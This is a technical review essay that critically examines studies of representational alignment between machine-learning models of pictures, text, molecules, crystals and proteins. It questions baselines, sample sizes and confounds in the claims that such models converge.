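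According to You and colleagues, models converge on relations among inputs, both local and global, and much less on distances. The conclusion about distances agrees with Gröger and colleagues' finding, but the claim about global relations is harder to defend. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of those that two trees shared. Most of the tree score therefore repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but with no established trend in model size.

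### Larger samples

All the vision and language results above come from about one or two thousand inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues (2026) extended the test to as many as a million pairs in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Neighbour overlap collapsed when k, the number of neighbours compared, stayed fixed, and held up only when k grew in proportion to the sample. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

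Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 in the smallest set to 0.0085 in the largest. This is partly because a larger sample fills in the space around each input, so its ten nearest neighbours are closer and the test becomes finer. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. Whether this counts as strong or weak agreement depends on the question, because the models clearly share information about fine differences but disagree on more than 99 per cent of the closest neighbours in the largest set.

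The decline was much smaller for pairs of vision models and almost absent for copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. Scores with k = 10 and k = 100 stayed within 4 per cent of each other when k/n was the same, which suggests that researchers should match this ratio when comparing studies.

These tests also pair each picture with one caption, although a picture could have many suitable captions and a caption could fit many pictures. Similarly, QM9 supplies one shape for each molecule, so strings and coordinates match one to one. If a dataset held fifty shapes of the same molecule, a string model would give all fifty the same embedding and could not rank them, while an interatomic potential could distinguish them. QM9 therefore provides favourable conditions for agreement between string and coordinate models.

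### The exposure of the results on matter

Neither distortion can raise the main scores of Edamadaka and colleagues by much. They compare only last hidden layers, so they don't search for the best-matching pair of layers. In their setting, CKNNA has a chance baseline of at most 0.0005 at any width. They also use narrow neighbourhoods, which make the test finer-grained and, if anything, lower the scores.

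The study also includes random embeddings as a lower baseline. This is a weaker control than shuffling, because the random embeddings had a much higher intrinsic dimension on QM9 than the trained chemistry models' embeddings. Shuffling a trained model's embeddings would preserve their geometry, and it takes little computation for neighbour lists.

Their trend for small molecules is more vulnerable to inflated scores. It relates each potential's energy error on QM9 to its similarity to the most accurate model, measured by distance correlation. They chose this global score because neighbourhoods may be less meaningful for inputs unlike the training data. But distance correlation has the same weakness on the diagonal as CKA. Every input is at distance 0 from itself in both models, and in wide random embeddings all other distances are nearly equal, so the two centred distance tables are similar.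 For independent, normally distributed entries, the formula gives a baseline of roughly 4d/(4d + n).

The number of structures therefore matters, and the paper is unclear about it. The figure's caption mentions 1,000 structures from QM9, while the methods section gives 50,000 for all four measures. The smaller number may refer only to the energy errors, since the team calculated those on 1,000 structures in the corresponding figure for OMat24. For embeddings with 512 independent entries, the baseline would be about 0.67 with 1,000 structures and 0.04 with 50,000. Real embeddings vary in fewer directions than they have entries, which lowers the baseline. With only five independent directions, it would be about 0.02 even with 1,000 structures. Most of the models have an intrinsic dimension near 5 on QM9, which suggests a low baseline. However, a curved five-dimensional surface can extend in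 many more than five directions, which would raise it.

A high baseline would produce a trend only if the more accurate potentials also spread their embeddings over more directions than the less accurate ones. A few hundred shuffles per model would determine whether the baseline explains the trend. The corresponding trend for inorganic materials is measured with CKNNA and does not have this problem.

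Shuffling also has a limitation, which affects the local scores too. It treats all inputs as interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not hold for grouped samples. OMat24 contains many distorted versions of the same crystals, and proteins come in families. Suppose that 50,000 structures fell into groups of 51 close relatives, and that two models both placed relatives nearest to each other but ordered them at random. Each structure's 25 nearest neighbours would then be a random half of its 50 relatives, so the overlap between the models would be about 0.5, a thousand times the baseline. Both models might represent only which elements are present. For such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only within groups, which would raise the baseline in this example to about 0.5 and lower the calibrated score to about 0.

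## Alignment among models of molecules and materials

### Models that read the same format

On the small molecules of QM9, Edamadaka and colleagues found the highest CKNNA scores between models that read the same kind of input. Interatomic potentials aligned strongly with one another, and so did the models that read SMILES or SELFIES strings. The paper's text ranks these scores but gives no values for individual pairs.

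For their main comparison, the team averaged over all versions of each architecture, whatever their size or training data, which can hide large differences. Orb V3 potentials, for example, come in two types. The conservative type calculates the force on each atom from the slope of the predicted energy, as physics requires. The direct type predicts the forces separately, which takes less computation. On QM9, the conservative models aligned strongly with MACE and EquiformerV2, two architectures with rotational symmetry built in, but the direct models aligned only weakly.

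Some potentials barely agreed. Using information imbalance on QM9, Edamadaka and colleagues found that models trained on the same dataset almost always encoded the same information, while models trained on different datasets often encoded unrelated information, even when both took coordinates as input. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which describes models trained on different datasets as having highly similar representations of small molecules. Both statements could be true of different pairs of models, since average similarity can be high even if many pairs match poorly. The large neighbourhoods in the imbalance plots also make the models look less alike. Even so, "highly similar" does not describe all of the potentials.

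The comparison on OMat24 is mainly between potentials, because SMILES has no notation for a crystal's repeating lattice. Although OMat24 is familiar data for most potentials, only the accurate ones aligned closely with one another. The inaccurate ones aligned weakly and held nearly unrelated information. Familiar data and a shared input format are therefore not enough for two potentials to align closely.

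### Strings and coordinates

Alignment was weaker between string models and interatomic potentials than within either group. The strongest alignment across the two groups was between SMILES models, particularly MoLFormer, and the Orb potentials.

Edamadaka and colleagues attribute the agreement to the shapes of the molecules in QM9. A SMILES string specifies a molecule's bonds, which largely determine its lowest-energy shape. For example, a single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.54 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) long, and a double bond is about 1.34. Every molecule in QM9 is close to its lowest-energy shape, so most of the information in its coordinates can be worked out from the string.

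This seems to explain why the two kinds of model can agree, but not why they do, because two models can hold the same information and still arrange molecules differently in their representations. It also does not explain why Orb stands out, since it applies to every model that reads coordinates.

The team concedes that the scores across formats look low next to those within a format, but points out that they exceed the highest scores between vision and language models. The molecular scores are not directly comparable with Huh and colleagues' best score for pictures and captions, 0.16, because they come from a different measure and a much larger sample.

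The larger sample makes the test finer and the molecular result more impressive. Shi and colleagues used nearly the same ratio of neighbours to inputs and found a median overlap of only 0.0085 for pictures and captions. A median overlap can't be compared directly with a maximum or with a CKNNA score, but a molecular score above 0.16 would probably be much further ahead of vision and language than the raw numbers suggest.

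However, QM9 is an easier test in another respect, because the SMILES string of a QM9 molecule leaves out very little, whereas a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Even ideal models of pictures and captions might never score close to 1, but string models and potentials could do so on QM9. The claim that molecules score higher is therefore plausible, but it does not show that chemistry models have converged further than vision and language models.

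Simple features could also raise the molecular scores, since both formats show how many atoms of each element a molecule contains. Ramakrishnan and colleagues counted 6,095 molecules in QM9 with the most common formula, C₇H₁₀O₂, so a random sample of 50,000 would include about 2,300 of them. If two models grouped molecules by formula and ordered each group at random, a molecule with this formula would share about 1 per cent (25 / 2,300) of its neighbours across the two models. For the common formulas, the formula alone therefore cannot produce a score above 0.16, and the models must share something more specific, perhaps rings or functional groups. Comparing each model with a plain list of atom and bond counts would show how much more they share.

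Something besides input format also separates the models. Edamadaka and colleagues used their scores to build a tree with similar models on nearby branches. MACE-OFF, a version of MACE trained on small organic molecules, was closer to the string models than to most other potentials, which were trained on inorganic materials.

At the workshop stage, Edamadaka and colleagues called the agreement across formats "modest". That still seems the better word, because the two inputs are nearly equivalent on QM9.

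### How many dimensions the embeddings use

Edamadaka and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings at about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex, and 10 for both OMat24 and OMol25. The estimates for most architectures fell within a fairly narrow range on each dataset.

The dimension appears to increase with the variety of the data. It is higher for OMat24, which includes distorted crystals, than for sAlex, and higher for OMol25, which has large, often high-energy molecules, than for QM9. If distorted shapes account for the extra dimensions, this supports the team's explanation of the agreement between string-based and coordinate-based models. In a dataset without distortions, strings leave out little of the information that a potential would represent.

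The remaining differences between models depend partly on how they treat rotation. An invariant embedding stays the same when the molecule rotates, and an equivariant embedding changes with it in a fixed way. Vanilla networks have neither constraint and may respond to a rotation in any way. Invariant embeddings had the lowest dimensions, and vanilla embeddings had consistently higher ones. Specifying an orientation takes three angles, so a network that records orientation could need up to three more dimensions without encoding any more chemical information.

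On QM9, general language model embeddings and random embeddings both had a much higher dimension than the embeddings of trained chemistry models. The results support the claim that chemistry models compress a given dataset to a similar degree, but not the claim that they keep the same variables.

### Computing one potential's embeddings from another's

Chorna and colleagues measured reconstruction errors between four potentials with very different designs. They used atoms from the Massive Atomic Diversity (MAD) dataset, which covers 85 elements. The average error was 0.66 with a single linear map for the whole dataset and 0.37 with a separate map for each small region.

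The table shows the average error for each source potential, whose embeddings the map uses to predict those of the other three.

| Source | Structures in training data | Entries per atom | Global error | Local error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0b3 | 1.58 million | 144 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| PET-MAD | 0.096 million | 512 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| DPA-3.1 | 163 million | 240 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| UMA-S-1P1 | 569 million | 128 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

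Each set of embeddings has a total variance of 1, so squaring an error gives the fraction of variance left unexplained. A single linear map typically has an error of 0.66, which leaves about 44 per cent of the variance in another potential's embeddings unexplained. This justifies Chorna and colleagues' conclusion that the potentials are distinct. The local maps have an error of 0.37, which leaves about 14 per cent unexplained. This suggests that much of the difference comes from a curved relation between the spaces, and less of it from missing information.

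The local error partly resembles a neighbour score, because each prediction starts from the average target embedding of the atom's neighbours in the source model. This average would be a poor guess if those neighbours were scattered across the target space. Each neighbourhood contains 128 to 240 of about 257,000 atoms, or 0.05 to 0.09 per cent, close to the 0.05 per cent that Edamadaka and colleagues used. A local error of 0.37 is therefore compatible with considerable agreement about which atoms are similar.

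PET-MAD was the best source for reconstructing the other models' embeddings, even though it had trained on by far the fewest structures. Because its training data came from the MAD dataset, Chorna and colleagues repeated the test on sAlex to check for an unfair advantage. PET-MAD came first again, with errors of 0.53 and 0.30. But it also has the longest embeddings of the four, which gives a linear map more features to use, so the result doesn't show that PET-MAD encodes the most chemical information. MACE-MP-0b3 was the easiest model to reconstruct, and DPA-3.1 was the hardest.

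For comparison, versions of MACE, one of the four designs, had average errors of 0.31 and 0.12 when trained on different datasets. The four designs thus differ from one another considerably more than these versions do.

The errors also depend on which layer the embeddings come from. Many potentials end with a small network that converts a general description of each atom into a prediction. Chorna and colleagues took their main embeddings from the end of this network. When they used embeddings from just before the network, the average errors fell to 0.54 and 0.30, which leaves about 29 and 9 per cent of the variance unexplained. Edamadaka and colleagues saved the last hidden layer before the readout, so for some potentials these lower errors may be the closer comparison.

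### Atoms described by their similarity to anchors

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, also examined single atoms, but their conclusion was more favorable to the idea of a shared representation. They used seven potentials: three sizes of MACE trained on data from the Materials Project, a MACE and a SevenNet model trained on OMat24, and two Orb V3 models, one conservative and one direct. Each model computed embeddings for 282,847 atoms in 27,136 crystals. According to Kakar, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

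To make the models comparable, Li and Walsh selected 100 of these atoms as anchors and chose them to be as varied as possible. They then replaced each atom's embedding e with a list of its similarities to the anchors a₁ to a₁₀₀:

z = [cos(e, a₁), cos(e, a₂), …, cos(e, a₁₀₀)]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The anchors are the same physical atoms in every model, but each model uses its own embeddings for them. If two spaces differ only by a rotation or uniform scaling, every atom gets the same list of cosines in both.

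In the new space, all seven models grouped the elements much as the periodic table does. The halogens formed one cluster and the chalcogens (oxygen, sulphur and their relatives) another, and fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine lay along a smooth path. A MACE network with random weights, used as a control, showed no such order, which indicates that the order comes from training and not from the architecture or the anchors.

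Li and Walsh then used Procrustes analysis to measure how well one model's space fits another's after the best possible rotation, with 1 being a perfect fit. The three MACE models trained on the same data scored above 0.86 with each other. Neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair of models, and close to 0 between the Orb models and those with built-in rotational symmetry. Li and Walsh concluded that the models converge on the same global geometry but differ locally, which is the reverse of the Aristotelian hypothesis.

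The reversal may be misleading. The highest global scores come from models that share an architecture and a dataset, so they provide little evidence about convergence between different designs. Li and Walsh also define their neighbour score as the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct atoms in the two lists combined. If two lists of 20 atoms have 11 in common, they contain 29 distinct atoms, and the score is 11 / 29, or 0.38. Under the definition that Huh and colleagues used, the same lists would score 0.55.

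The neighbour scores were considerably higher before the conversion to anchors. The conversion reduces each embedding to a list of 100 cosines, which ignores the embedding's length and may lose some of its detail, so part of the local disagreement comes from the method.

The conflicting results for Orb are harder to explain. Edamadaka and colleagues found that conservative Orb V3 models aligned strongly with MACE, while Li and Walsh found almost no shared neighbours between them. One possible reason is symmetry. In table salt, for example, all the sodium atoms occupy equivalent positions. A network with rotational symmetry gives such atoms the same embedding, up to rounding errors, so they become one another's nearest neighbours. The Orb models did not give equivalent atoms the same embedding in any of the crystals that Li and Walsh checked, and the embeddings changed when a crystal was rotated.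 Averaging over all the atoms in a structure, as Edamadaka and colleagues did, may cancel some of these differences. The studies also used different data, as Edamadaka and colleagues compared the models on small molecules and Li and Walsh compared them on crystals.

### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

The choice of models can't account for all of the disagreement between these studies. Edamadaka and colleagues included PET-MAD, the small version of UMA and several MACE models, and Chorna and colleagues used the same models or closely related ones. Only DPA-3.1, the hardest to reconstruct, is missing from Edamadaka and colleagues' set.

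A more important difference is that Edamadaka and colleagues averaged embeddings over atoms. Two potentials could give ethanol the same average even if one places the embeddings of its two carbon atoms far apart and the other places them close together. Chorna and colleagues argue that averaging discards significant information, and they tested this by adding statistics for each structure, such as how widely its atoms' embeddings spread and how lopsided the spread is. With eight orders of these statistics, the average errors between models rose to 0.87 and 0.83.

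Some of this increase may reflect a harder fit, since the descriptions were eight times as long and the test set held only 9,461 structures, compared with more than 258,000 atoms. But the two-dimensional maps also suggest that the longer descriptions differ more between models. With plain averages, the maps of the four potentials were loosely similar, each with one elongated cluster and the other structures scattered around it. With the additional statistics, the cluster broke up in three of the four maps, and each model's map looked different. The mapping method uses the structures' energies to make the maps more consistent, so it may slightly exaggerate even the loose similarity.

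The measures also respond to different things, so neighbour agreement and reconstruction error can both be high. Suppose that 50,000 structures form groups of 26 close relatives. In both models, some entries of the embedding record the group in the same way and account for 56 per cent of the variance. The other entries record details of the individual structure that are unrelated between the two models.

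With a total variance of 1, the average squared distance is 2 × 0.44 = 0.88 between members of the same group and 2 between structures from different groups. If there are enough independent entries to keep the distances near these averages, the 25 nearest neighbours of each structure are the other members of its group in both models, so the neighbour overlap is 1. A linear map recovers the group entries and none of the details, so the global error is √0.44, or 0.66, which happens to equal the average that Chorna and colleagues found. Both teams would be right about these two models, although one would call them highly aligned and the other would call them distinct.

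Real potentials are unlikely to divide so neatly, and the low neighbour scores for single atoms suggest that they share less than this example assumes. But one of Li and Walsh's results fits the same pattern. For the oxide Na₃MnCoNiO₆, they averaged the anchor-based lists over all atoms and compared each model's average with that of the largest MACE model. The cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.87 for five of the other six models and 0.54 for the conservative Orb model. These values are hard to interpret without a baseline, because if the entries are mostly positive, as Li and Walsh indicate, even two unrelated materials would score well above 0.

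They then compared two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, which contain the same elements in the same proportions but arrange the atoms differently. Within each model, the representations of the two forms had a similarity of at least 0.95. Subtracting one form's average representation from the other's removes everything the forms share, including what is common to all materials, and leaves only how the model distinguishes them. The similarity of these differences to those of the largest MACE model ranged from 0.14 to 0.47. The potentials' representations of the compound were largely similar, but their representations of what distinguishes its two forms were much less so, even though a main purpose of a potential is to predict the energies of different arrangements of the same atoms.

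## Alignment between protein sequence and protein structure models

Edamadaka and colleagues compared models that read a protein's amino acid sequence with models that read its folded structure. On entries from the Protein Data Bank, these aligned nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of string and coordinate models did on small molecules from QM9. The QM9 scores exceeded 0.16, so the protein scores are probably around 0.3 or higher. In the workshop version of their paper, they also described the alignment between protein models as "strong".

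The alignment between protein sequence and structure models is somewhat surprising, because predicting a protein's shape from its sequence was an unsolved problem for decades. By contrast, a QM9 molecule's SMILES string nearly fixes its shape. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that large sequence models implicitly learn the constraints of protein folding.

### How sequences reveal contacts

Folding brings together residues (amino acids in a protein) that are far apart in the chain. Two residues that touch have to fit each other. A mutation in one may make the protein unstable, and a matching mutation in the other can make it stable again. Over many generations, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which biologists call coevolution.

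Suppose that positions 10 and 50 of a protein touch, and that each holds either lysine (K), which has a positive charge, or glutamate (E), which has a negative one. Opposite charges attract, so mixed pairs are more common among 100 related sequences:

| | E at position 50 | K at position 50 |
|---|---|---|
| K at position 10 | 40 | 10 |
| E at position 10 | 10 | 40 |

A protein language model has to predict the hidden letter at position 50. Its training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct letter. Both letters are equally common at position 50, so a model that ignores position 10 can do no better than p = 0.5, a loss of 0.69. A model that uses position 10 can give the more likely letter a probability of 0.8, which lowers the average loss to 0.50. Training therefore rewards the model for linking the two positions, even though the data don't specify which residues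 touch.

Biologists used coevolution long before protein language models existed. *Foundation models in molecular biology* describes how they compared many related sequences, worked out which residues interact, and predicted the structure from these interactions. One of their methods, direct coupling analysis, accounts for pairs of residues that vary together only because both touch a third residue. These methods need a collection of related sequences for every protein, while a language model receives only one sequence, so any information about coevolution it uses must already be in its weights.

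### Stored statistics or folding physics

In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) examined what ESM2 has stored by replacing each residue of a protein with each of the 20 amino acids in turn and recording how the model's predictions changed at every position. In the example above, replacing lysine with glutamate at position 10 would lower the predicted probability of glutamate at position 50 from 0.8 to 0.2. The prediction would stay the same at a position that varies independently of position 10, so a strong response suggests that two positions are in contact.

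The test covered 1,431 proteins and included only pairs of residues more than 24 positions apart. For a protein of 300 residues, it used the 150 pairs with the strongest responses. On average, 80 per cent of the selected pairs were in contact in the experimental structure, although ESM2 had learned from sequences alone. A simpler statistical model fitted to each protein's relatives reached 67 per cent. An additional component trained on known contacts raised ESM2's figure to 87 per cent.

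Two findings suggest that ESM2 did not learn the physics of folding. First, it predicts structure better for proteins with many relatives in its training data, which should make no difference to a model that works from physics. Second, Zhang and colleagues collected 18 protein variants that lack part of a folded region, including a variant of human myoglobin missing two helices. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM2, gave the rest of the myoglobin chain almost the same shape as in the complete protein, with an average deviation of 0.81 ångströms. That shape exposes water-repelling residues that the helices would have covered, so the chain would more likely be unfolded. AlphaFold2, which reads related sequences directly, made the same apparent mistake. The error is probable but unconfirmed, because Zhang and colleagues had no experimental structures of the variants.

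They then hid all of a sequence except two 11-residue segments that touch each other, and gradually revealed more of it. When the segments were close together in the chain, the model recovered half of the contacts once it could see about 16 more residues on the outer side of each segment. Revealing residues next to the segments was about three times as effective as revealing the same number at random. The recovery was often abrupt. In the bacterial protein SusD, ESM2 predicted no contact between two distant helices with 13 extra residues on each side and recovered it completely with 14.

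Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM2 looks up statistics for pairs of motifs, which are short stretches of sequence that recur in different proteins. A rough parameter count makes this plausible. Storing the statistics for every pair of positions in 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion parameters, but about 4 billion would be enough if each position interacts with only four others. ESM2 models stop improving much at a similar size, around 3 billion parameters. The experiments show that ESM2 can predict contacts without the complete sequence, but they do not rule out that it also recognises complete folds.

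Later accounts disagree about how much these models learn. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that they capture which residues are likely in a given context, and that researchers wrongly treat this as an ability to infer how sequences are related by evolution. Biohub, a research organisation that distributes ESM2's successor ESM C, claims that the model's features "capture fundamental principles of structure and function". Zhang and colleagues' results support a more limited version of that claim. Physics influenced which mutations survived, so sequence statistics contain some information about it, but a model can use that information without being able to work out how a new or damaged chain would fold.

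### Which pairs test the claim

Edamadaka and colleagues' list of protein models has seven sequence entries and four structure entries, which makes 28 pairs across formats. They differ in how independently the two sides were trained:

| Training | Pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The same network on both sides | ESM3 given a sequence and ESM3 given a structure; the same for ProstT5 | 2 |
| Different networks, at least one trained on both formats | For example, ESM2 with ESM3 given a structure, or ESM3 given a sequence with ProteinMPNN | 16 |
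| Separate networks for sequence and structure | ESM2 or ESM C with ProteinMPNN or ESM-IF1 | 10 |

The two pairs in the first row are weak evidence about convergence. ESM3's inputs include the amino acid sequence, the backbone coordinates and a structure symbol for each residue, according to *PPI2Text* (2026), which uses ESM3 to encode proteins. ESM3 learned to fill in hidden parts of one kind of input from the others, and ProstT5 learned to translate between amino acids and structure symbols. Both tasks encourage a network to represent a protein similarly in either format. *Contrastive learning unites sequence and structure in a global representation* (Yanai et al., 2026) describes another model trained to integrate the two kinds of information. In all three models, agreement between the formats comes at least partly from joint training.

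The 16 pairs in the second row are more informative, but at least one network in each pair has learned to connect the formats. If ESM2 agrees with ESM3's structure embeddings, that may be because ESM3 also learned from sequences. In the preprint *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models*, Steenwyk broke the embeddings of ESM2 and ESM3 into simpler features and found that 78 per cent of them matched between the models, compared with 14.2 per cent in a shuffled control. This is strong evidence of shared content, but it does not test sequence against structure, because both models learned from sequences.

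The ten pairs in the last row come closest to such a test, but the paper's text does not state whether "nearly twice as strongly" holds for them. They would not necessarily score lower than the jointly trained pairs. In vision and language, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that separately trained models can align more closely than models trained to match pictures with text. Still, a claim about independent convergence should be based only on these ten pairs' scores.

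Even these pairs are not fully independent. All four designs were trained to predict amino acids, and their last hidden layer comes just before that prediction, so some of the similarity could come from the shared training target.

Another concern is that the structure models' embeddings may contain sequence information. *Fast uncovering of protein sequence diversity from structure* (2024) describes both models as having an encoder that processes the backbone and a decoder that produces the sequence one residue at a time, using the residues it already has. Edamadaka and colleagues took their embeddings from the last hidden layer, which would normally belong to the decoder. If they gave the decoder the protein's real sequence, the embeddings would include information from it. Embeddings from the encoder alone would avoid this problem.

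The models' training data also overlap, since they come from the same public protein databases. *Fast uncovering of protein sequence diversity from structure* notes that ESM-IF1 was trained on millions of structures predicted by AlphaFold. Edamadaka and colleagues do not mention this in their summary of the models. AlphaFold relies partly on coevolution, so some of the same evolutionary statistics may have reached ESM-IF1 through the predicted structures. ProteinMPNN was not trained on these predictions, so it is the better choice for comparison with ESM2.

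The same paper also tested how well sequences generated by the two structure models reproduce coevolution, the tendency of positions in natural proteins to vary together. Both models did worse than the paper's own, and ProteinMPNN did much worse on longer proteins than on shorter ones. If structure models capture coevolution only partly, coevolution may not be the main reason they align with sequence models.

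### From contacts to similar proteins

Coevolution explains how a sequence model can learn which residues touch within a protein. The alignment score compares whole proteins, and averaging the embeddings over residues removes information about which residues touch. A sequence model could therefore predict every contact correctly and still arrange proteins differently in its embedding space than a structure model does.

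A simpler explanation is that related proteins have similar sequences and shapes. The Protein Data Bank also contains many entries for the same protein, for example with different drugs bound to it. Edamadaka and colleagues' random sample therefore probably includes many groups of related or repeated proteins. Like the distorted crystals in OMat24, these groups can raise the neighbour scores even if neither model has learned anything about folding. QM9 has far fewer near-duplicates, so the difference between proteins and small molecules may partly reflect the databases.

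Sampling one protein from each family would remove much of this effect. The most informative cases would be proteins with similar folds but no recognisable sequence similarity. If a sequence model placed them close together, it would have to represent something about the fold.

Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, compared embeddings directly with known structures, without averaging. They used 1,377 proteins from SCOPe, a database that classifies proteins by structure. For each protein, they linked every residue to its k nearest residues in space, did the same with the residues' embeddings in ESM2, and counted the links that differed. They divided this count by the count for random points, so a value below 1 means the embeddings reflect the structure.

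The deeper layers of ESM2 matched residues' k nearest neighbours in space better than chance. The match was closest at k = 2 and at about k = 8, and weakened for larger neighbourhoods. The result at k = 2 is unsurprising, because a residue's two nearest neighbours in space are usually the ones next to it in the chain. At k = 8, many of the neighbours are still only a few positions away, especially in helices. These results show that ESM2 encodes local structure, but they are weaker evidence that it encodes the overall fold.

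Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen also treated each protein's embeddings as a curve and found that these curves differ much less between proteins than the real structures do. A protein language model can thus contain a good deal of structural information without reproducing the variety of protein shapes in the geometry of its embeddings.

The layers that matched the structures best were usually near the end of the network, but not the last. Edamadaka and colleagues used the last hidden layer, so they may have underestimated how much structure the sequence models encode. That choice would lower the scores for proteins, whereas duplicates and joint training would tend to raise them.

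### Models trained on other targets

Genome models read DNA, which contains the information in a protein's sequence and information the sequence lacks. For example, the DNA triplets GAA and GAG both encode glutamate, so a genome model can distinguish genes that give a protein model identical input. Gala and Marghi (2025), in *Do DNA and Protein foundation models represent genes differently?*, grouped genes using embeddings from both kinds of model. They expected differences because protein models relate a gene to the structure and function of its product, while DNA models relate it to how cells regulate its activity. Strong agreement between the two kinds of model would be harder to attribute to a shared training target, though both would still depend on evolution.

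Interatomic potentials offer a more independent comparison because they learn from calculated energies and forces, not from evolutionary patterns. According to Edamadaka and colleagues, *Representing local protein environments with atomistic foundation models* (Bojan et al., 2025) showed that embeddings from potentials describe the surroundings of atoms in proteins well enough to predict NMR chemical shifts accurately. These shifts are small, directly measurable changes that surrounding electrons cause in the magnetic response of an atom's nucleus. The finding shows that potentials encode useful information about proteins at the scale of a few atoms, but it does not show that they group whole proteins as sequence models do.

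Edamadaka and colleagues also ran UMA, one of the potentials, on structures from the Protein Data Bank, but they discuss only the sequence and structure models in their treatment of proteins. Comparing UMA with ESM2 on unrelated proteins would avoid both the shared training target of predicting amino acids and the problem of duplicates. However, UMA learned from systems much smaller than most proteins, so a low alignment score could simply mean that it does not work well at that size.

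## Alignment between general language models and scientific models

General language models and interatomic potentials have different input formats and training targets, so a shared format or target could not explain agreement between their representations. Edamadaka and colleagues report such agreement for the small molecules in QM9, but only when the language models received the molecules as SMILES strings.

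### Three language models as encoders

The team tested a distilled DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 30B and GPT OSS 20B. The paper gives two sizes for the DeepSeek model. Its table of models lists R1 at 685 billion parameters, but its methods section describes a version "distilled onto Llama 8B", an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers. The team almost certainly ran the smaller model, because their four graphics processors had 320 gigabytes of memory in total, and 685 billion parameters would fill about 340 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The results therefore concern models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

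Each model received the molecules in three forms. The first was a SMILES string with a long prompt that told the model to treat SMILES as molecular graphs, ignore formatting and place similar molecules close together. The second was the same string with a one-sentence prompt, "You are a domain-agnostic scientific encoder," which the team added because extra instructions might draw attention away from the molecule. The third was a list of atomic numbers and coordinates with a similarly short prompt.

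A language model computes one list of numbers for each token (a short piece of text), and the paper does not specify how the team combined these lists into one embedding. If the team averaged over the entire input, the embedding would depend on the length of the molecule's string, even if the model had extracted nothing else from it. These models process text from left to right, so the prompt's tokens, which come first, have the same embeddings for every molecule. If the prompt had 200 tokens, it would make up 95 per cent of the average for a string of 10 tokens and 91 per cent for a string of 20. Using only the last token's embedding, another common choice, avoids this problem.

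### Strings and coordinates

When given SMILES strings, the language models aligned strongly with the specialised string models, which surprised Edamadaka and colleagues. The language models also aligned with the interatomic potentials about as well as the specialised string models did. When given coordinates, the language models produced embeddings that the researchers describe as near-noise.

The coordinate printout is a difficult input for a language model. The paper's example has 21 atoms and therefore 63 coordinates, each with ten decimal places, and it does not list the bonds. To find that the first two atoms, a carbon and a hydrogen, share a bond, one has to compute the distance between them from their coordinates, √(0.595² + 0.905² + 0.105²), or about 1.09 ångströms. The molecule has 210 pairs of atoms, and rotating it would change nearly all the coordinates. Potentials usually work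 with distances from the start, whereas a language model would have to compute them from digits.

The paper also prints what Qwen3 wrote when it continued from a similar input. Qwen3 mistook the condensed formula at the top of the printout for a malformed SMILES string, and it counted nine carbons and nine hydrogens, although the list has seven carbons and ten hydrogens. The team took the embeddings before Qwen3 generated any text, so the sample only illustrates the difficulty.

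The printout names every element and contains more information about the molecule than the SMILES string does. The models' alignment therefore depends on the notation, which counts against the idea that they represent a molecule independently of how it is written. They may still have a weaker kind of chemical knowledge that lets them extract chemistry from a familiar notation but not from a table of numbers.

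The language models' embeddings have a high intrinsic dimension, and they seem to encode many differences between inputs that chemistry models ignore, perhaps including details of spelling and position. The strong alignment between the two kinds of model suggests that they still share enough information to determine many of the nearest neighbours, but this shared information is only part of what the language models encode.

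### Agreement through shared characters

A general language model and MoLFormer can both take SMILES strings as input, so their embeddings could align simply because both reflect which characters a string contains. For example, ethanol (CCO) and dimethyl ether (COC) both have two Cs and one O. A model that only counted characters would give them the same embedding, although at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. Two such models would have nearly identical neighbour lists without representing much chemistry.

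In *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, Sieben and Zimmermann (2026) found that an untrained network comes close to counting tokens. They trained a series of small chemical language models and compared them with a network of the same design with random weights. For each of ten kinds of edit, such as changing a single atom, they took 1,000 pairs of molecules and trained a classifier to tell the original from the edited version by the embedding. The trained models did no better than the untrained one. Sieben and Zimmermann explain that the untrained network acts roughly as a random linear projection of the token counts, which largely preserves distances. As expected, the untrained network failed when an edit moved a group to another position on a ring, because the token counts stayed the same.

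Two untrained networks that read the same strings could therefore share many neighbours. The random baseline in the alignment study does not account for this, because its random embeddings contain no information about the molecules. An untrained copy of Qwen3 would be a stricter baseline.

Character counts could even produce some agreement with potentials, which don't take strings as input, because the counts reflect a molecule's composition and hint at its rings, branches and double bonds. General and specialised string models align equally well with potentials. This may be because the general models have learned as much chemistry as the specialised ones, or because most of the agreement comes from what any network can pick up from a SMILES string and depends little on training.

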